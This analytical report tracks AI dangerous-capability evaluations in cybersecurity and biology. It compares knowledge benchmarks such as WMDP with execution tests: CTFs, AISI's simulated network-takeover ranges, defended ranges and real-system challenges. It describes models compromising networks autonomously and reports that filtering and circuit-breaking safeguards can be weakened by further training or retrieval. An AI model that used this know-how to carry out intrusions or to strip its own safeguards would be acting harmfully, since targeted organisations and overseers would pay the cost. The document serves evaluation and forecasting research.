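| Technical non-expert | 90% with ten tries, by December 2024 | Between 55% (March 2024) and 79% (August 2025) |
| Apprentice | Just over 10% in early 2024, 50% in 2025 | 55% in March 2024, 79% in August 2025 |
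| *Cybench* | 55% in September 2025, 100% by February 2026 | 79% in August 2025, 91% in April 2026 |
| Expert | 0% until April 2025, 73% in April 2026 | Below 79%, as far as Grok shows, then 91% in April 2026 |

Scores on the easiest CTFs clearly rose while knowledge scores were still rising. Models could solve nearly all of these CTFs by late 2024, and Grok's WMDP score was still only 79% in August 2025. Another company's model may have scored higher than Grok. But for knowledge scores to have levelled off first, some model would have needed about 90% by October 2024, only seven months after the best published score was GPT-4's 55%.

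Success on apprentice-level tasks rose by about 40 points while WMDP scores rose by 24. WMDP scores passed 50% first. GPT-4 scored above 50% when tested in March 2024, when the best models could do only about a tenth of the apprentice-level tasks. Models reached 50% on those tasks in 2025. The lag was between ten months and two and a half years, depending on when in 2025 they reached it and whether one counts from GPT-4's test or its release a year earlier.

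The first success on an expert task came at least 13 months after GPT-4 scored 55%. This gap is the strongest evidence that knowledge came first, but it doesn't fit the claim that knowledge had saturated before execution improved. Models began solving expert tasks in 2025, and Grok gained another 12 points on WMDP after August of that year.

The lag disappears if it is measured by when models saturated each benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 had solved every *Cybench* challenge that Anthropic ran by February 2026, two months before Grok 4.20 scored 91% on WMDP's cyber questions. Those dates come from different companies' models, so the order could easily be reversed, but there is no sign that knowledge scores levelled off for long before capture-the-flag scores rose sharply.

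CTF results did trail scores on textbook security questions. GPT-4 scored 84.5% on MMLU's computer-security questions in March 2024, and *Cybench* scores didn't pass 80% until November 2025, at least 20 months later. WMDP's cyber scores may have risen later than MMLU's because many WMDP questions, like CTFs, require working through code. An evaluator who had waited for WMDP's cyber score to flatten before running CTFs would have started after models had finished *Cybench*.

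## When could models carry out a whole intrusion?

A model that solves very hard hacking puzzles may still be unable to take over a network. An intruder has to find a way from one machine to the next, remember what it learned hours earlier and recover when an attempt fails. AISI tests these abilities with its cyber ranges. The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network with around 20 machines in four subnetworks. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

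In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to take over The Last Ones from start to finish. The table also includes later results from AISI and from a joint test with CAISI (2026), the successor to US AISI.

| Model | Release | Average progress (32 steps) | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
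| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | – | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | – | – | 6 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 |

By July, four closed models (which only their developers can run) had completed the range. The best model finished it in seven of its ten attempts, and the second best in six.

With so few attempts, the difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview could be luck. If they were equally good, a gap at least that wide would still appear more than a third of the time. The results on the Cooling Tower range make a real improvement more likely, because the earlier version never completed it and the newer one did in three of ten attempts. The earlier version got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so its failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

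Finishing a long chain takes very high reliability at each step. Suppose an agent gets past every step with the same probability *p* and stops at its first failure. It then finishes all 32 steps with probability *p*³², and the average number of steps it completes is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{32} p^k = \frac{p\,(1-p^{32})}{1-p}$$

An average of 16 steps corresponds to a *p* of about 95.3%, and an agent that reliable would finish about 22% of its attempts. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps but never finished in ten attempts, and an agent with that *p* would fail all ten only about one time in ten. Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps would imply finishing nearly half the time, but it finished three times in ten. The later steps are probably harder than the earlier ones, so average progress makes a model look closer to a full takeover than it is.

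Reliability improved quickly in this period. On AISI's CTFs, McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved harder challenges and succeeded more consistently on those they could solve. Both improvements help with a 32-step attack, where one failure can end the attempt.

### How the token budget changes the answer

AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on The Last Ones, 40 times its limit for the easier CTFs. AISI estimates that a full run with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 cost about $85 at the developer's prices.

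Smaller token budgets hide much of the difference between models. The Decoder notes that on AISI's chart, GPT-4o's curve flattens early, while the newest models' curves climb steeply past one million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every run at one million tokens would have missed most of what the newer models could do.

Even 100 million tokens may be too few. McFadyen and colleagues measured how fast each model was still improving at the limit. If *y*(*C*) is the percentage of steps a model has completed after *C* tokens, their measure is

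$$g = \frac{y(C) - y(C/2)}{\log_{10} 2}$$

This measure estimates how many percentage points ten times as many tokens would add if the recent trend continued. Three of the five models examined were still improving by at least one point on it. One point is only about a third of a step on The Last Ones, so this result doesn't show that a larger budget would have let those models finish.

The other two had levelled off, probably for opposite reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, seems to have reached the limit of its ability early in the attack, while the newer version of Mythos Preview levelled off near the end of it.

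Token budgets and the number of attempts also affect how reliable the date of the first takeover is. AISI gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at most 10 million tokens, and it ran several models from late 2025 only five times at 100 million. A model with a 30% chance of finishing each attempt would fail all five 17% of the time. Still, AISI probably didn't miss a takeover in 2025, because Opus 4.5, from November, got about as far as the open-weight model GLM-5.2, which reached step 11 on average, according to CAISI.

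### A hardened network

AISI deliberately built a route to takeover into The Last Ones. Its Zero Energy range has no such route and much stronger security. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*).

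| Model | Release | Takeovers | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, so its true success rate in this setting is unlikely to be below about 78%. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". The NCSC described the wider change in the title of its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

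Between two models released three months apart, success on Zero Energy rose from no runs to every completed run. Someone tracking only completed takeovers would have had no warning from this range. A time limit could also have hidden the change. If AISI had stopped each run after a day, GPT-6 Astra would have finished fewer than half of them.

AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards turned off, so the public versions may refuse or fail at tasks that the tested versions completed. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The model's times and costs may therefore be too low.

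A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" cyber threshold if, without human help, it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High". Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached Critical. According to Constantin, AISI thinks the Zero Energy results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the threshold.

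### Gaining access and avoiding detection

On The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, the model starts with access to the network and can set off alarms without consequence. A real intruder has to get in first, and may have to work slowly or abandon a promising route to avoid detection.

Models may have little trouble getting into poorly secured systems. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). But Martin also reports that no rise in cyberattacks had yet matched the record rate at which software makers were issuing security fixes. So by September, better results on ranges hadn't produced an obvious surge in actual attacks.

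Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* adds some of the missing difficulty. Irregular studies real incidents and turns the attacker's decisions into an attack tree, a diagram of possible routes to a goal and what each one requires. A tree for getting into your own locked shed might have one branch for finding the spare key and another for calling a neighbour who has one, which works only if the neighbour is home. Irregular then builds a new, private network around the tree, with monitoring tools that react to the agent and simulated employees who vary in how cautious they are.

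GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 27% of the time on these scenarios and GPT-6 Astra 59%, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. This rise was less abrupt than on Zero Energy, where the score jumped from zero to complete success. An average over several scenarios usually rises more gradually than the score on a single range, because some scenarios are easier than others. The average doesn't show how much the monitoring tools hindered either model.

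### Adding defenders

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacking AI agent on the same networks with and without other AI agents defending them. The attacker's success rate ranged from 41% to 100% without defenders and from 0% to 55% with them.

On two networks, one with six machines and one with 30, the attacker captured every flag when unopposed and none against the best of three defensive strategies. In a military-style exercise, it took all 16 machines when unopposed and none when the network was defended. Defence worked less well on a simulated business network, where it slowed the attacker to a third of its unopposed speed and reduced the number of machines taken by 45%.

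The choice of defending model mattered too. A small model made for companies to run on their own computers matched Opus 4.6 as a defender in several scenarios. On the business network, it noticed the attacker ten times sooner, but it failed to change stolen credentials and locked itself out. The attacker took 11 of the 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

These results probably overstate how well AI would protect a real company. In one strategy, the defender had full control of every machine and could apply the same security policy across the network. Few companies would give an AI agent that much control, and Martin quotes an NCSC official's warning that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. The runs on the six-machine and 30-machine networks also lasted only an hour, so a defender that merely delayed the attacker could appear to have stopped it. Several of the researchers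 work for companies with products in this field.

The experiment does show that a model's score on an undefended range is a poor guide to how it would perform on the same network with a capable defender. It also suggests that ranges could stay useful for longer if models also defended them, because a better model can improve both the attack and the defense.

### Tests on real systems

Simulated networks may still contain weaknesses that real products lack. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* instead tests agents on real phones, routers, databases and other software, with their normal defences in place. Irregular sets the goal and the starting point but doesn't plant a flaw or suggest a route. A hidden marker, which the agent can reach only by achieving the goal, confirms success.

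Irregular's results for two OpenAI models are:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra did much better than its predecessor but failed every Elite challenge. So although it reliably takes over AISI's hardest range, it still fails against some real targets.

The difficulty labels are rough. Both models did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones, which shouldn't happen if the labels were accurate and each group were large enough. Because the challenges have no planted flaw, Irregular has to estimate their difficulty before any model tries them, and it warns against reading much into a single estimate.

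It is also harder to date progress with *FrontierCyber* than with a simulated range, because a challenge changes once someone publishes or fixes a flaw. Irregular therefore compares models only on the same version of the test and at the same time. Results from June and September could differ because the targets had become easier, even if the models were equally capable. Many of the challenges also involve a single device or program, so they test whether a model can break into something real more than whether it can cross a whole network.

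### Novices with chatbots and with agents

Agents have also changed how much a person needs to know to use a model for hacking. In an earlier RAND study, novices and more technical users had up to eight hours to work on capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges with chatbots from August 2025. RAND found no statistically significant uplift, and participants almost never solved the harder challenges.

In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets Claude issue commands on a computer. They used Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers' instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and they stepped in mainly when a process froze.

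The title slightly overstates the result, because no novices took part in the retest. Some beginners might struggle to install the program or notice that it had frozen. The retest also used newer models and let them act for themselves. Running the August 2025 models as agents would have shown how much each change mattered.

Beginners in Active Site's biology trial had to carry out a model's advice by hand, whereas the person in Sperisen and colleagues' retest had almost nothing to do. In cyber, connecting the model to a command line can therefore remove a delay caused by the user's inexperience. Removing that delay in biology would take something like a robotic lab.

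Sperisen and colleagues saw a model save time and money by building on progress that a different model had left on the target. Leftover progress could help a real attacker in the same way, but evaluators should reset the target before every attempt if they want to compare models fairly.

### From expert puzzles to whole networks

No model could complete an expert-level AISI CTF before April 2025, and Mythos Preview took over AISI's range The Last Ones in April 2026, so the first successes were at most about a year apart. AISI also ran older models on the range, back to GPT-4o, so the lag isn't just a result of when AISI built it.

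Other starting points give very different lags.

| Earlier result | Date | Lag to first takeover of The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 scores 55% on WMDP's cyber questions | By March 2024 | At least 25 months |
| First success on an expert CTF | April 2025 at the earliest | At most about 12 months |
| Opus 4.6 solves every *Cybench* challenge Anthropic ran | By February 2026 | At least 2 months |
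| Grok 4.20 scores 91% on WMDP's cyber questions | By April 2026 | None visible |

A model could answer half of WMDP's cyber questions about two years before any model took over a simulated network. But the first published WMDP score near the ceiling came in the same month as the takeover, so waiting for published scores to level off would have given no warning of a complete intrusion.

Hardened networks followed soon after. GPT-6 Astra, the first model to solve Zero Energy, came out five months after Mythos Preview.

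### Open-weight models

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are going through the same sequence some months later. On AISI's CTFs, GLM-5.2 was four months behind. On The Last Ones, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier.

GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had similar CTF scores, but GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps on the range and Opus 4.6 averaged 16. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked a particular hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence than the CTFs because it has few of them, but the comparison suggests that a good CTF score isn't enough to predict how far a model will get through a network.

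Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 in July 2026, three months after Mythos Preview, and planned to make it available for download that month. Kimi K3 took over The Last Ones once. Its average progress was closer to that of Opus 4.6, released five months before it, and well short of the 28.5 steps that the best US models averaged. Kimi K3's delay behind US models therefore looks shorter when measured by first success than by average progress.

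Kimi K3 was much further behind at writing exploits, the programs that take advantage of a software flaw. AISI and CAISI gave it 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs website code. It never achieved the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The best models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Evidently, a model can get through a weakly defended network that has a route planted in it without being able to write the most powerful exploits.

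Zero Energy has no planted attack route and would be a harder test for these models. AISI has so far published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, so it isn't yet known how long open-weight models lag behind closed ones on hardened networks.

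## Does knowledge make execution possible, or do both follow general ability?

In both fields, models usually passed a given score on questions before passing it on tasks, although in cyber this order disappeared near the maximum score. At least three explanations fit this pattern.

The obvious explanation for a link between knowledge and execution is that agents need the knowledge to carry out the tasks. An agent can't exploit a kind of flaw it knows nothing about. If this is the main reason, removing the relevant facts from a model should ruin its performance on tasks that need them, even if its other abilities are unchanged. Restoring the facts should restore its performance.

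Alternatively, both scores may depend on general ability, with execution tasks needing more of it. Knowledge scores could then rise first even though knowledge isn't what makes execution possible. In that case, removing hazardous facts from a model would lower its execution scores much less than if execution depended on those facts. Models could also pass an easy execution task before a hard set of knowledge questions, and the lag between the two scores would shrink whenever models improved faster.

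Test design may also partly explain why knowledge scores rise first. Evaluators wrote most of the question sets before the agent tasks, often as four-option multiple choice. They give credit for each question separately, whereas an agent usually has to finish a whole challenge to earn any credit. If test design matters, the lag should change when evaluators change the scoring or the scaffold, even with the same models.

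All of these can be true at once, so the useful question is how much of the lag each accounts for.

### A simple model of the lag

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They assumed that the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* follows a logistic curve:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

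*C* is the model's general ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* sets how steeply scores rise. A model scores 50% when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The formula resembles item response theory, but applies to whole tests instead of single questions.

Suppose that the best models gain *r* points of ability a year. They reach 50% on a knowledge set of difficulty *D*ₖ and later on an execution task of difficulty *D*ₑ, so

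$$\text{lag} = \frac{D_e - D_k}{r}$$

Knowledge doesn't cause anything in this model, and yet it comes first whenever the questions are easier.

The lag also depends on how fast models improve. Epoch AI maintains a version of the scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 150. The best non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year, while the best models have gained 14 a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. If an execution task is 14 points harder than a question set, the lag is 28 months at 6 points a year and 12 months at 14.

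Steepness matters too, because the two curves can cross. To score a share *p*, a model needs an ability of

$$C = D + \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Take an invented question set with difficulty 130 and a shallow curve (*α* = 0.1), and an invented set of tasks with difficulty 140 and a steep one (*α* = 0.3). At 14 points a year, the lags are:

| Mark | Ability needed for questions | Ability needed for tasks | Lag |
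|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 108 | 133 | 21 months |
| 50% | 130 | 140 | 9 months |
| 90% | 152 | 147 | −4 months |

The cyber results look rather like this when set beside Epoch AI's index:

| Model | General index | WMDP cyber | *Cybench* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 122–126, depending on version | 55% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | – | 17.5% |
| o1 | 143 | – | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 143 | – | 38% |
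| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 147 | – | 55% |
| Grok 4 | 147 | 79% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 150 | – | 89% |
| Grok 4.20 | 152 | 91% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155 | – | 100% of 35 tasks |

Models needed an index of at most 126 to pass 50% on WMDP's cyber questions, and between 143 and 147 to pass 50% on *Cybench*. To score near 90%, they needed about the same index on both. We would expect this pattern if WMDP scores rise gradually with the index and *Cybench* scores rise steeply, which explains how knowledge could lead at 50% but not at 90%.

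*Cybench* scores also rank the models in exactly the same order as the general index. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* reports that the index uses almost no cybersecurity tests, so this match isn't built in. But the scores also rise in order of release date, so anything else that improved steadily over those years would fit just as well.

### Why long tasks can seem to arrive suddenly

An agent must pass all 32 steps to take over AISI's cyber range The Last Ones, so a small gain in success on each step greatly raises its chance of finishing. The table assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, that success on a single step follows a logistic curve with *α* = 0.2, and that ability rises by 14 points a year.

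| Success per step | Success over 32 steps | Time since 90% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | – |
| 97% | 38% | 5 months |
| 99% | 72% | 10 months |

Scores on a test that graded the steps separately would rise by only nine points in those ten months and might look close to saturated. Over the same period, the full attack would go from rarely succeeding to being likely to succeed. So a flat knowledge score followed by a sudden jump in execution isn't good evidence that knowledge made execution possible, because steady progress in a single ability can produce both.

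The same assumptions give the delay caused by length alone. For a task of *n* steps, the time between 50% success on a single step and 50% success on the whole task is roughly

$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{1}{\alpha r}\ln\frac{n}{\ln 2}$$

For 32 steps, this is about 16 months. Each doubling of the number of steps adds three months, or seven months at the older pace of 6 points a year. As models' ability rises steadily, the length of task they can finish therefore grows exponentially.

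Ho and colleagues found an exponential relationship of this kind in real data. They compared models' general ability with METR's time horizons, which measure how long a person would need for the tasks a model can complete at a given success rate. General ability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, explained 75% by themselves, compared with 62% for a typical benchmark with enough data. Epoch AI warns that comparing models released over several years can inflate such correlations, because models that far apart differ on almost any task.

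The assumption that steps are independent and equally hard fails in several ways, and the errors don't all point in the same direction.

One very hard step can block everything after it. An agent that always passes 31 of 32 steps and always fails the other averages 97% per step but never finishes. The simple calculation would give it a 36% chance of finishing. This may be why GLM-5.2 stalled after step 11.

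Retries can raise an agent's chance of finishing a task. If an agent with a 90% chance at each step can try every step twice, and the tries are independent, its chance per step rises to 99% and its chance of finishing rises from 3% to 72%. This works only if the agent notices that it has failed and the failure does no lasting damage. Retries carry little risk on The Last Ones, where there is no penalty for setting off alarms, but they would be much riskier against an alert defender.

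A lucky or unlucky choice can also affect every step of an attempt. Suppose that an agent chooses a good plan half the time and a bad one otherwise, and passes 99% of steps with the good plan and 81% with the bad one. It still passes 90% of steps on average, but it finishes about 36% of its attempts, rather than the 3% expected if steps failed independently. Evaluators therefore can't infer the chance of a complete intrusion from average success on single steps, or the reverse, without knowing how failures cluster.

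### Do the scores follow one general ability?

The earliest direct evidence about hazardous knowledge comes from *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether benchmarks presented as measures of safety actually measure general capability. It applied principal component analysis to models' scores on 12 general tests, including MMLU and school mathematics, to find the weighted sum that captured the most variation between models. For the 26 chat models, this sum captured about 70% of the variation.

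Ren and colleagues then compared each model's rank on that number with its rank on WMDP. The correlations were −87.5% for biology, −81.1% for chemistry and −86.0% for cyber. They are negative because a high WMDP score was counted as less safe, so models that were more capable in general usually had more hazardous knowledge. For comparison, Ren and colleagues cite a correlation of 81.5% between the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams.

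These results are strong, but they come from models of 2024 or earlier. The models also ranged in size from half a billion parameters to some of the largest open models of the time, and nearly every test will rank such different models in a similar order. Ren and colleagues measured hazardous ability only with WMDP, so they show that hazardous knowledge follows general ability, but not whether skill at hacking or lab design does too.

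In more recent results that include agent tasks, Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. We would expect a bigger drop if knowledge and execution were largely separate abilities.

There is some sign of a separate agent skill, though. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the main component accounts for about half the variation between scores. Models score high on a second, borderline component when they are good at office work and operating a computer but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. The highest scorers on this component are all versions of Claude.

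The article describes two reasons why a single component might dominate. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together only because developers work on all of them. The two worlds look nearly identical in benchmark data but have very different implications for the lag. In a contingent world, a company could shorten the lag by training a model heavily on hacking tasks, without changing the model's score on knowledge questions.

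Cyber results from 2026 slightly support the contingent view. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into an index and found Claude Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI's September data include no general score for Mythos Preview, so it may have been ahead in general ability too. GPT-5.5 is a clearer case because it was about three months ahead of the cyber trend, while its general score was slightly below the trend for leading models. However, the difference is small enough to be noise.

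Counting the factors that underlie language models' scores won't settle the question either, because the number depends heavily on which tests and models are analyzed. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that Burnell and colleagues found three factors in 2023, while Ilić found only one that year.

Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, analysed 192 models' answers to more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks. Three factors explained 77% of the variation: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. These factors describe behaviour, so they can't show whether hazardous knowledge and execution share a cause, but they are a reminder that refusals can vary separately from ability. If a model refuses hazardous questions but carries out disguised tasks, or the other way round, the lag between its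 knowledge and execution scores will be misleading.

### A forecast that was too slow

A good test of the general-ability explanation is whether general measures can predict agent scores in advance. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (February 2025) tried this. They first projected how models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, would rise with release date. They then used a logistic curve to predict scores on agent benchmarks, including *Cybench*, from those ratings.

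One test compared six forecasting methods on past results from 38 models. Predicting scores through the models' ratings gave a typical error of 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 when predicting them directly from release dates. This supports using a general measure, but none of the six benchmarks required models to act as agents.

Pimpale and colleagues predicted that *Cybench* scores in January 2026 would be 55% with a simple scaffold and 66% with the best available scaffolds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had already reached 55% in September 2025. By November the best published score was at least 82%, so the higher forecast was at least 16 points too low.

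The best agents were forecast to solve 90% of the tasks around December 2026, with a 95% interval starting in April 2026. In February, Anthropic ran Opus 4.6 on 35 of the 40 tasks, and it solved them all. If it had failed the other five, it would have scored 87.5%, and solving just one of them would have brought it to 90%. The best agents therefore almost certainly reached 90% before the interval began.

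The error most likely comes from the projection of general ability, not from the link between ability and *Cybench*. Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might be too conservative because they had fitted their trends mostly to models from before the reasoning era. Epoch AI's trend line for non-reasoning models, extended to January 2026, reaches about 141, while the trend for reasoning models was then at about 156. That gap equals more than two years of progress at the non-reasoning models' pace.

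In the simple model of the lag, this is an error in *r*, which makes every predicted execution date too late. The failed forecast is therefore compatible with the general-ability explanation. It would support that explanation much more strongly if someone had put the ratings that models actually achieved into the second half of the method and got the right *Cybench* scores. Without that check, extra training on hacking tasks could also explain part of the miss.

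### How much comes from the tests?

Multiple-choice questions give knowledge a head start. On a four-option test, a model that guesses whatever it doesn't know needs to know only a third of the answers to score 50%. One can remove the effect of guessing with

$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{\text{score} - 0.25}{0.75}$$

The correction lowers GPT-4's score on WMDP's cyber questions from 55% to about 40%, so it hadn't passed 50% in March 2024. Grok 4's score drops from 79% to 72%, so on these scores, the date when corrected scores passed 50% is between March 2024 and August 2025. The first takeover of The Last Ones came 8 to 25 months after that date, compared with at least 25 months using the uncorrected scores. The choice of scoring rule could therefore account for more than half of the apparent lag.

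Some multiple-choice questions are even easier because they can be answered without knowing the subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions. When they removed every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, only 868 of the 1,273 questions remained. A score of 50% on this test is therefore little evidence of biological knowledge, and even the human baseline of 61% is only 15 points above the score from picking the longest answer.

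A weak scaffold can lower execution scores. Pimpale and colleagues got about 33% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, while the best public scaffold got 62.2% from the same model. A gap that large would equal many months of model progress. They saw a much smaller difference on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench, probably because fewer people had tried to improve scaffolds for it.

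The method also tends to overestimate the difficulty of new tests. Ho and colleagues point out that this happens when few models have done well on a benchmark, because nearly all the scores then lie on the flat lower part of the curve. Many execution tests are new, so early estimates of their lag behind an older question set will probably be too high.

Even so, knowledge did come before execution. GPT-4 would still have scored 76% on WMDP's biology questions after the correction for guessing, and models still couldn't design a whole plasmid more than two years after GPT-4's release. Scoring has the largest effect in cyber, where the starting score was close to 50%.

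### What happens when the knowledge is removed?

To find out whether an agent needs hazardous knowledge, researchers have to remove that knowledge from the model and leave its other abilities intact, because correlations aren't enough to tell.

O'Brien and colleagues came close to doing this. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. Their filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. One version discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the total. In another, a second model reviewed the flagged documents from the last stage of training, so that harmless biology could stay in.

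Filtering greatly reduced the models' hazardous knowledge. On a version of WMDP that hid the other answer options, the filtered models did no better than chance, and they showed no noticeable loss on general tests. They still lacked much of this knowledge after O'Brien and colleagues trained them further on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out.

This kind of intervention can test whether execution requires hazardous knowledge, but O'Brien and colleagues measured only question answering. They didn't train the models to act as agents or test them on troubleshooting, design or hacking tasks. The experiment shows that developers can remove hazardous knowledge without much damage to general ability, but not how the loss would affect execution.

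Li and colleagues' unlearning method would make a less conclusive test because it also damaged one model's knowledge of ordinary computer security. If that model then failed at hacking, we couldn't tell whether it failed for lack of hazardous knowledge or ordinary knowledge.

Search tools also weaken the prerequisite explanation, because a model may not need to remember what it can look up. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked models to answer them with and without the relevant abstract. Given the abstract, both filtered and unfiltered models performed well. Access to the right passage can therefore restore much of what filtering removes, at least for answering questions.

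That was an easy form of search, because the models didn't have to find the abstract, and O'Brien and colleagues designed each question to be trivial for a non-expert who had it. A real agent would have to know what to look for, choose between sources and combine facts from several of them. By 2025, AISI's plasmid agents could find DNA fragments in databases but still put them together in the wrong order, which suggests that retrieval restores facts more readily than the skill of using them.

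O'Brien and colleagues also tested circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of a topic. Models treated this way struggled to answer even when given the abstract, but further training on hazardous text removed that protection. Unlike filtering, which removes stored facts, circuit breaking interferes with using facts from any source.

A decisive experiment would give the same harmless design tasks to filtered, circuit-broken and ordinary versions of one agent, each with and without a search tool. If stored knowledge is a prerequisite, the filtered agent should fail without search and recover with it. If general ability matters more, the filtered agent should do nearly as well as the ordinary one even without search. The ordinary version would have to succeed fairly often for the comparison to work, and a 6.9-billion-parameter model that scores about 50% on WMDP would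 probably fail in every condition.

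## Is the gap regular enough to serve as a warning?

A lag of roughly constant length can help with forecasting even if nobody knows what causes it. The table lists the main lags from both fields. "At least" marks a lower bound, either because no model had reached the later mark when testing ended or because a model had probably reached the earlier mark before anyone tested it.

| Field | Earlier mark | Later mark | Lag in months |
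|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Experts' 38% on AISI's open-ended questions (start of 2024) | Experts' 44% on text troubleshooting (mid-2024) | About 6 |
| Biology | Same | A feasible protocol, 5 out of 10 (late 2024) | About 11 |
| Biology | Same | Experts' marks on image troubleshooting (mid-2025) | About 18 |
| Biology | Same | A correct plasmid from start to finish (none by October 2025) | At least 21 |
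| Biology | Human baseline of 61% on WMDP (by March 2024) | Better lab results for beginners on three core tasks (not shown by August 2025) | At least 17 |
| Cyber | 50% on WMDP's cyber questions (by March 2024) | 50% on apprentice CTFs (during 2025) | At least 10 |
| Cyber | Same | First success on an expert CTF (April 2025 or later) | At least 13 |
| Cyber | Same | 50% on *Cybench* (September 2025) | About 18 on published scores |
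| Cyber | Same | First takeover of The Last Ones (April 2026) | At least 25 |
| Cyber | About 90% on WMDP's cyber questions (April 2026) | About 90% on *Cybench* (by February 2026) | About −2 |
| Cyber | Same | First takeover of The Last Ones (April 2026) | About 0 |
| Cyber | First success on an expert CTF (April 2025 or later) | First takeover of The Last Ones (April 2026) | At most 12 |
| Cyber | First takeover of The Last Ones (April 2026) | First takeover of Zero Energy (September 2026) | About 5 |

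In biology, the completed lags run from 6 to 18 months, and the unfinished plasmid lag had already passed 18 months when AISI's published results ended. In cyber, the lags run from slightly below zero to more than two years. Much of the cyber range comes from the choice of starting score, because the lag is long when measured from 50% on WMDP but disappears when measured from near 90%.

The three completed biology lags show how little a forecaster could do with such data. Their mean is 11.7 months and their standard deviation, *s*, is 6.0. If they were random draws from a bell curve, a 90% prediction range for the next lag would be

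$$\bar{L} \pm t\,s\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{n}}$$

With *n* = 3, the multiplier *t* is 2.92 and the range is −9 to 32 months. The plasmid lag may well fall inside that range, but almost any lag would. The lags also aren't really random draws, because they share a starting date and evaluators chose the later tests to be more demanding.

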